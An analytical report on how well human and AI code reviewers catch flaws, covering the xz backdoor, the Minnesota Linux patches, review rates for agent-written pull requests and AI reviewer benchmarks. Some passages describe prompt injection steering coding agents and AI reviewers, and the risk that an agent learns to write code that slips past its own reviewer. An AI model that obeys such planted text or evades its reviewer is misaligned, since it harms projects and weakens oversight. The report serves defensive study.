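The last figure shows that a catch rate measured in an experiment can overstate the protection a project gets, because in an experiment a flaw counts as caught once the reviewer reports it, even if it is never fixed. The figure doesn't measure how many flaws got through review, since some of the unresolved concerns weren't real vulnerabilities. In OpenStack and Qt, the main reasons for not fixing an identified flaw were disagreement between author and reviewer and the view that it wasn't worth fixing yet.

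Charoenwet and colleagues also compared the comments with 378 published vulnerabilities in the two projects. Errors in handling memory and other resources accounted for 17–29% of the known vulnerabilities but only 4–9% of the weaknesses that reviewers raised. Reviewers may have overlooked these errors, or the errors may be more likely than other weaknesses to become serious enough for a published report.

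### Do many eyes make public code safer?

The writer Eric Raymond argued in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", a claim he named Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. People often cite it as a reason to trust public code, and the argument is sound if many competent people read the code with security in mind. A public licence allows them to do this but doesn't ensure that anyone has the time or a reason to.

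OpenSSL is a well-known counterexample. Its Heartbleed flaw, disclosed in 2014, let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and keys. The faulty code had been public for about two years, in a library that a large share of websites used. Very few people were paid to maintain the library, and most of the companies that depended on it had little reason to read the code themselves.

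Adding reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In Chromium OS, the number of people reviewing a file wasn't significantly related to whether they caught the flaw. This fits the experimental evidence that reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, but it doesn't prove that a second reviewer is useless, since projects may assign more people to harder changes.

Paul and colleagues also cite a test of Linus's law by Meneely and Williams, who found that source files were more likely to be vulnerable when many developers had worked on them. That result is about people who write code, so it is little evidence of whether more readers help. But a popular public project tends to attract both writers and readers, and extra contributors can introduce flaws as well as find them.

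None of these studies compares public and private versions of similar code. A private project has fewer potential readers, but it can require a paid colleague to examine every change. For any given line, one colleague who reads it carefully is more useful than thousands of people who could read it but don't. Public code still has the advantage that anyone who becomes suspicious later can investigate without asking permission.

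### The University of Minnesota's patches to Linux

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a well-reviewed public project would accept deliberate flaws. They used false names to send a few small patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each patch fixed a minor problem but was also meant to create a memory error. They said they warned maintainers before any harmful patch could be merged. They argued in their paper that open-source projects were vulnerable to this kind of attack, partly because a small patch can complete a security flaw whose other parts are already in the code.

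The maintainers had not agreed to take part. In April 2021, after another member of the research group sent patches that maintainers considered worthless, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and reported that review had worked as intended, with maintainers catching or ignoring all of the invalid patches. In one case the researchers tried to write a harmful change but misunderstood the surrounding code, so the patch was correct.

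The researchers and the board drew opposite conclusions partly because they counted different things. The researchers counted flawed patches that maintainers responded to favourably, while the board counted those that entered the kernel. By the board's measure, an ignored patch is a success even if nobody noticed the flaw. The sample was also so small that, even if maintainers had knowingly rejected every harmful patch, the true share that would get through could still be as high as about half.

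The clean-up provided less disputed evidence. Volunteers rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university, most of them made in good faith. They found that 39 still needed fixing and that later changes had already repaired another 25. Maintainers had therefore accepted 64 faulty changes, about 15% of the total. Most of these faults were probably not exploitable, so 15% isn't a rate of missed vulnerabilities.

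### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, relied on trust built up over years rather than on deceiving a reviewer with a single patch. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and did useful work for more than two years. The project had one overworked maintainer, and other accounts, which investigators now suspect were part of the plot, pressed the maintainer to share the job. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to merge changes and publish releases.

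In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the service that administrators use to log in remotely. Most of the hostile code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the instruction that activated it was only in the package that users downloaded.

Someone who reviewed every readable line in the repository would therefore not have seen the complete attack. As with the plugin flaw described earlier, the code people installed differed from the code others could review. A project can reduce this risk by having an independent system build each package from the reviewed source and compare the results. This comparison would not reveal anything hidden in the source itself, such as the disguised test data.

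Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in March 2024 while measuring the performance of a test system. Remote logins were using more processing power than they should and taking about half a second longer. Freund traced the delay to xz and published a warning. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but not most of the stable versions that companies run.

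Openness helped here, because Freund could inspect the code without permission and others could quickly confirm his finding. But he started investigating because of a slow login, which a better-written backdoor might not have caused. Review before merging offered little protection because the attacker had become one of the people who decided what to merge. An outsider who hides an instruction in a bug report doesn't have that power and still needs someone in the project to accept the resulting change.

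### Who reviews changes written by agents

Coding agents can open pull requests much faster than people can read them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, AI systems alone reviewed another 23%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

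A few projects have a large influence on these figures. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same collection and found that one repository supplied 8,913 of the pull requests and 22 repositories supplied half. Duma and colleagues made a fairer comparison in repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. People took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. Both true figures may be higher, because a maintainer can read and merge a change without commenting.

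However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A person can tell an agent to make the tests pass without looking for a missing permission check.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) includes newer data from 2,860 public repositories, covering only merged changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had received no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written changes, which held steady at about 14%. Projects apparently began to treat agents' work more like anyone else's.

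The same data look less encouraging when we consider who did the reviewing. The table gives the average across projects for the whole period, including the early months when review was rare.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who opened the pull request or ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
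| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the second row can support opposite conclusions. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and agents' changes get more independent review than human ones. If the agent is just a tool, that person is reviewing their own work.

The stricter reading seems safer against prompt injection. The person who assigned the upload report to the agent had already read it and judged it a reasonable task, so they might also accept a change that does everything the report asked for. GitHub guards against this by not letting the person who requested its agent's work approve the result.

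These figures and the earlier ones on unresolved concerns suggest a fuller way to estimate how often human review stops a flaw:

P(review stops the flaw) = P(someone reviews the change) × P(reviewer notices the flaw) × P(project acts on the concern)

If reviewers noticed half the flaws in the changes they review and projects acted on 92% of their concerns, human review of 88% of agents' changes, as in early 2026, would stop about 40% of flaws. Reviewing only half of the changes, as in mid-2025, would stop about 23%. The catch rate is invented and the other figures come from different projects, so the calculation only illustrates how much review coverage matters. It also assumes that flaws are spread evenly, whereas an attacker could look for projects that rarely review agents' work. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared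 with 25% of agents' bug fixes.

### How long review takes and which security changes pass

Projects merge agents' changes faster than human ones, but the relative gap is narrowing. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agent-written change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. For human-written changes, it rose from about five hours to eight. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of the human ones. A quick merge isn't necessarily careless, since some changes are trivial and the person who ran the agent may have checked the work before the pull request was opened.

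Security changes appear to receive more attention in review. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 agent-written pull requests related to security, such as fixes for vulnerabilities or changes to login systems. Projects merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The median review took 3.9 hours for the security pull requests and about seven minutes for the others.

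Much of the difference in merge rates comes from which agents did the work. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two thirds of all the pull requests in the collection but less than a quarter of the security ones, and projects merged around 86% of its pull requests whether or not they concerned security. If the non-security pull requests had come from the same mix of agents as the security ones, projects would have merged about 64% of them, and the gap would have been about three percentage points instead of 16. The mix of agents may also explain part of the difference in review time.

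Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined whether reviewers rejected insecure changes. They applied a stricter definition of "security-related" to the same collection, which left 675 pull requests, of which projects had merged 354 and rejected 219. They ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on the code before and after each change, and it raised new alerts for about 14% of the merged changes and 13% of the rejected ones.

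Reviewers' decisions therefore had almost no overall relationship with the tool's alerts, even for changes explicitly about security. Projects often rejected changes for other reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. Many alerts may have been false alarms that reviewers were right to ignore, so the result doesn't show that 14% of the merged changes were vulnerable. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that reviewers checked an agent's security fix for vulnerabilities before merging it.

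### Are reviewers becoming less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that people change how they review agents' code as they see more of it. The study covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of people's review histories to 36.8% in the later part, while requests for changes fell by about half. Comments on specific lines became 22% less frequent between people's earliest and latest reviews.

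Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers grew used to acceptable code and inspected it less closely. Reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Agents' changes didn't get smaller either.

However, the agents also received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it. They would also have had less to comment on, so fewer comments don't prove that they read less carefully. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue grew, but nobody recorded how long people spent reading.

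Other measurements suggest the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes that projects merged without human review fell sharply. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. All these findings can be true, because a project may start requiring review for every agent-written change while its most frequent reviewers become quicker to approve. None of the studies measured how many vulnerabilities the reviewers caught, which would settle whether review had become less effective.

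The claim that people read agents' code less closely comes mainly from what they say about themselves and their colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues used AI models to sort the arguments in 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review, then mapped the supposed causes and effects by hand. Many writers said that reviewers skim because there is too much code. Others said that AI-written code looks so polished that reviewers become less careful, or that it is hard to judge because no human author can explain what it was meant to do. The researchers present these as hypotheses to test. People who write about AI tools may not be typical developers, and some sell code review products.

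In interviews with 15 professional engineers for *From Preventive to Reactive*, one participant admitted that they had become lazy with AI tools and no longer read code line by line. Another thought that colleagues were blindly accepting code. Others said they checked AI-written code carefully before running it. The participants disagreed about whether the tools made engineers less aware of security.

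Fourteen of the engineers also completed programming tasks with an AI assistant while the researchers watched. Only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a user's profile accepted the identity given in the request without checking it, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The invoice function had the same kind of flaw. The other engineer asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws, even though they had just discussed security in the interview. The researchers observed this behaviour directly, but the study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show whether the same engineers would once have been more careful.

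## What AI reviewers catch

Companies that sell coding agents now also sell AI reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. An AI reviewer can read every change, including those no person would have looked at. How many flaws it finds depends heavily on the kind of flaw and on what it can read besides the change itself.

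### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a model that reads a pull request's title, description and diff (the lines added and removed) once and returns comments. This is quick and cheap, but a diff doesn't show how the rest of the program uses the changed code. The invoice function, for example, might be safe if another part of the program checks who owns the invoice.

Newer AI reviewers are agents that can open files outside the diff. GitHub's Copilot code review searches the whole repository for context and can consult connected tools such as an issue tracker. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer that could also read the repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one given only the diff.

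Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product that sends several agents to examine a change at once, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks the suspected bugs against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. The remaining bugs appear as comments, ranked by severity. A review takes 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. GitHub estimates that a Copilot review usually costs between five cents and five dollars, plus the computing time.

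Copilot's code review skips some files, including those that list a project's dependencies, such as *package.json*. Since agents often obey malicious requests to install a package, a project that relies on Copilot's review needs a separate check on new dependencies.

AI reviewers differ in what happens after they find a problem. Anthropic's never blocks a merge by itself, but a team can write a rule that blocks the change based on the number of serious findings. Copilot's reviews are also advisory by default. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that, since September, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires. With this setting on, a change that needs only one approval could reach the main code without a second person reading it.

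Some products also repair the code. A developer can pass Copilot's suggestions to GitHub's coding agent, which opens a new pull request with the fixes. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a similar arrangement, in which someone tags Claude on a review comment and Claude pushes a fix.

An AI reviewer also reads untrusted text, because the author of a change controls its code, comments and description. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, showed that text in a third-party library could steer Claude Code and Codex when a user asked them to review the library's security. Copilot reads its instruction files from the branch under review so that colleagues can test changes to them. But the tests in live pipelines showed that an altered instruction file can corrupt an AI reviewer's judgment, so a person should read any change to those files before trusting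 the review.

### One change or the whole codebase

A reviewer decides whether a change is safe to merge, but some AI tools instead search a whole codebase for flaws in code that the project accepted long ago. OpenAI released one such tool, Codex Security, as a preview in March 2026. Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* reports that the tool tries to work out how an application is structured and which parts carry the most risk.

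A search of this kind can find a planted vulnerability that every reviewer missed, but users may already be running the vulnerable code by then. There is also far more code to examine, with no diff to narrow it down. A tool's catch rate on single changes therefore doesn't show how well it would search a codebase, or vice versa.

Reviewing a change sometimes also reveals older bugs, which Anthropic's reviewer labels separately. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an example from TrueNAS, a maker of storage software. While reviewing a change to encryption code, the tool found an old bug nearby that wiped the program's cache of encryption keys each time it synchronised.

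### From spelling mistakes to real bugs

In early 2025, Copilot's reviewer was almost useless for security. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested the preview version by submitting deliberately vulnerable programs as pull requests. The seven datasets contained hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, but Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling or minor style, and didn't identify any SQL injection or cross-site scripting. It reviewed 1,011 files of WebGoat, a program for teaching web vulnerabilities, and made one comment, about a typo.

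Copilot missed the flaws both in samples of about ten files and when given a thousand files at once, an unrealistic test because few developers would submit that many. Its results also varied between attempts. One program received no comments the first time and seven the second.

These results are from an older version of the reviewer. GitHub has since given it access to the whole repository. Until August 2026, however, its automatic reviews of pull requests opened by GitHub's own coding agent were more limited than its other reviews, as GitHub (2026) acknowledged when it removed the restriction.

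More recent tests use real pull requests. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers raise the same concerns as people. They turned each of 234 human review comments, from 184 pull requests, into an automatic test that failed on the original code and passed once the problem was fixed. An AI reviewer then examined each pull request without seeing the human comments, and a coding agent revised the code following the AI reviewer's advice. The AI reviewer got credit for a concern if the matching test then passed.

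| AI reviewer | Comments per pull request | Human concerns resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| At least one of the four | – | 41.5% |

These rates probably understate how many problems the tools found. Of the 234 tests, 192 checked the text of the code instead of running it, so a tool could find the right problem, suggest a different fix and still fail. In one case, Claude Code and the human reviewer both warned that a database field was too short. Claude Code suggested a longer limit, but the reviewer had asked for a field with no length limit, so the benchmark counted a miss. On the 42 tests that ran the code, three of the four tools scored 38.1%.

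The benchmark also can't show that people are better reviewers overall, because it contains only problems that people had found. Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand and judged 77 useful. The tools commented more than people did on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less on design and documentation.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known bugs in Python projects to the merged pull requests that had introduced them, then tested whether AI reviewers could find the bugs. The two best systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini to write a review, criticise it and revise it. Each found about 33% of the bugs and 46–49% of the most severe ones.

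Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that chooses a reviewer because its comments seem sensible could therefore end up with one that misses most of the serious problems.

Both benchmarks consist mainly of ordinary bugs, so catch rates for security flaws may be lower. Zhao and colleagues found that existing AI systems that write review comments did worse on security than on general feedback.

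### Blocking a change for the right reason

An AI reviewer can block a dangerous change but complain about something harmless, and the developer may then fix the harmless part and leave the vulnerability in place. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewers block a vulnerable change for the wrong reason. For each vulnerable pull request, they recorded in advance the real flaw and the evidence in the code that would establish it. They then scored separately whether the reviewer blocked the change and whether it named that flaw.

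One study compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with its own reviewer, PRGuard, on 31 pull requests. CodeRabbit leaves comments, so the study counted any serious security finding as a block. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the changes but named the real flaw in only 16. PRGuard, running the DeepSeek v4-pro model, blocked 22 and named the flaw in 22.

The difference was largest for flaws that consist of a missing protection:

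| Type of flaw | Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unsafe in the code | 17 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| A necessary check missing | 14 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

One of the missing checks closely resembled the invoice flaw. A change let users resume a paused job by sending its identifier, but the program never checked that the job belonged to the user's project. Anyone with the identifier of another project's job could read its data. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets.

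CodeRabbit also did worse when the evidence was outside the changed files. It named the flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the changed files contained enough evidence, and in none of the other seven. Access to the whole repository doesn't always solve this. Chen and colleagues let a Codex agent search freely in three cases where the evidence was in a similar but unconnected part of the program. The agent blocked the change in four of six runs but never named the real flaw.

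AI reviewers find a deleted check more easily than one that never existed. PRGuard named the flaw in all 37 further cases where the change visibly removed a protection. It named the flaw in three of the seven cases where the change fixed part of a problem but left out a necessary protection. An AI reviewer would therefore be much more likely to catch the flaw in the invented upload fix than the one in the invoice function.

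The comparison doesn't show that PRGuard is the better reviewer, because 12 of the 31 flaws were in the test only after an earlier run of PRGuard, with a different model, had discovered them. On the other 19, CodeRabbit and PRGuard each named 12. Most of CodeRabbit's wrong diagnoses were on the flaws PRGuard had discovered, where it blocked ten changes but named only four flaws. The study is good evidence that a block can be misleading, but how often that happens depends a lot on which flaws are in the test.

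Repeating a review can also change the verdict. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 vulnerable changes, the two verdicts differed for up to a quarter of them, depending on the model.

### Why a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that three deployed AI reviewers caught 85–91% of 1,088 planted memory-safety flaws and did worse on long histories of changes. It did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, which matters because a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every flaw. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on code that describes computer hardware, AI reviewers rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. One older model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but gave the right reason for only 41%.

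The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that a reviewer flags. Even a low rate can produce many more false warnings than true ones, because most changes are harmless. In an invented example, a project receives 1,000 changes, of which 10 are vulnerable. Its AI reviewer catches 90% of the vulnerable changes and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 9 vulnerable changes and about 50 harmless ones.

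| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless changes | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only about 15% of the warnings are true. In general, if *v* is the share of changes that are vulnerable, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are true = v × c / (v × c + (1 − v) × f)

Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase this share to only about 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to about 48%.

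If each warning takes 15 minutes to check, the team in the example spends about 15 hours to find nine vulnerabilities, which many projects would gladly accept. The greater risk is that people who see more than five false warnings for every true one stop reading the warnings carefully.

Real error rates can give similar results. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short, self-contained functions. If 10% of the code were faulty, 34.7% of their rejections would be of correct code, or 59.2% under a different set of labels for what counts as correct. If only 1% were faulty, the error rates behind the 34.7% figure would make about 85% of rejections wrong, very close to the figure in the invented example.

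Chen and colleagues measured false alarms by giving PRGuard 50 changes in which the project had fully fixed the flaw. It blocked four or five of them, depending on the model. All of these changes involved security-sensitive code, so this 8–10% rate may be higher than the rate for everyday changes. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six it reviewed, but with so few cases its true rate could be as high as about 39%.

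The companies that make AI reviewers publish less complete figures. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure isn't comparable to the 5% above because it is a share of findings, not of harmless changes, and engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. It gives no catch rate, so the figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

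At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of the other comments may also be correct, since an author can agree with a comment and still decide that the problem is not worth fixing.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that they deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want each comment to have a high expected value, which they calculate as

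P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

How readily a reviewer should report possible flaws depends on how much harm a missed one could do. A comment that is probably wrong may still be worth checking if it concerns a bank's login system. Teams can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report more or fewer uncertain findings. But in an earlier version of their benchmark, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026, *CR-Bench*) found that reviewers designed to find every hidden issue could bury the real ones among spurious findings.

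### Combining people, AI reviewers and tests

As with several human reviewers, the benefit of adding an AI reviewer depends on how much their misses overlap.

AI reviewers overlap a lot in the concerns they catch. If the four tools tested by Zhang and colleagues had missed concerns independently, together they would have resolved about 69% of them. They actually resolved 41.5%. Using all four instead of Claude Code alone would resolve about nine percentage points more of the concerns, but would give developers more than two and a half times as many comments to read.

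People and AI reviewers may often miss different problems. The tools resolved 20–32% of the concerns that people had raised in one benchmark, and the best systems found about a third of the bugs that projects had merged in the other. If AI reviewers mostly missed the same problems as people, they would probably have done much worse on the merged bugs. The benchmarks used different tools and kinds of problem, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

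Stronger evidence comes from the vulnerabilities that PRGuard discovered in real projects. Chen and colleagues selected about 80 past changes for it to review, and it blocked 19. The researchers confirmed 14 of the flaws in the source code and demonstrated working attacks on 12, all previously unreported, in five widely used projects. The experiment doesn't show how many flaws PRGuard missed, but the ones it found had escaped whatever review the projects did.

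However, both human and AI reviewers often overlook missing checks. Chromium OS reviewers missed most of the recorded access-control flaws, and CodeRabbit failed to name most of the missing checks. An attacker who gets an agent to leave out a permission check could therefore get past both.

Written rules about who may see what data can help AI reviewers as well as people. Anthropic lets teams give its reviewer a file of instructions, and its sample file includes a rule that database queries must cover only the caller's own organisation. With a similar rule about customers, the reviewer would know what to look for in the invoice function. Anthropic advises keeping the file short, because a long one makes the most important rules less effective.

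A security test, such as one where Bob tries to open Alice's invoice, can enforce the same rule on every change without depending on anyone's attention. AI reviewers may help a team notice missing tests, because they point them out more often than people do.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents can replace human reviewers. It relies partly on agents' rapid progress at fixing real bugs, from about 2% of the tasks in a well-known benchmark to more than 50% of a curated subset by late 2024. Models have improved since then, and those tested in the two benchmarks of general bugs are no longer the newest, so current AI reviewers may do considerably better. But fixing a bug that somebody has described doesn't show whether an agent can find unnoticed bugs or judge whether a request is legitimate, which a reviewer has to do when an attacker wrote the bug report.

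Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide what to merge, because even the best systems in their test missed two thirds of the known bugs. Zhang and colleagues also see AI reviewers as a complement to people. A team can let an AI reviewer approve routine changes but require a person's approval for changes that affect permissions, passwords or the build pipeline. GitHub supports this by letting administrators choose which files Copilot may approve.

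A human review is more useful if the reviewer reads the code change before the AI's comments, which can otherwise influence where they look. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat an AI review that finds no problems as a guarantee that the code is safe.

They also warn that OpenAI's coding agent might learn to write code that gets past its reviewer, because both are the same underlying model. Authors act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the agent, compared with 53% on human ones. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But in a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code. A team can use another company's reviewer as a precaution, although the overlap among the four tools suggests that it would still miss many of the same bugs.
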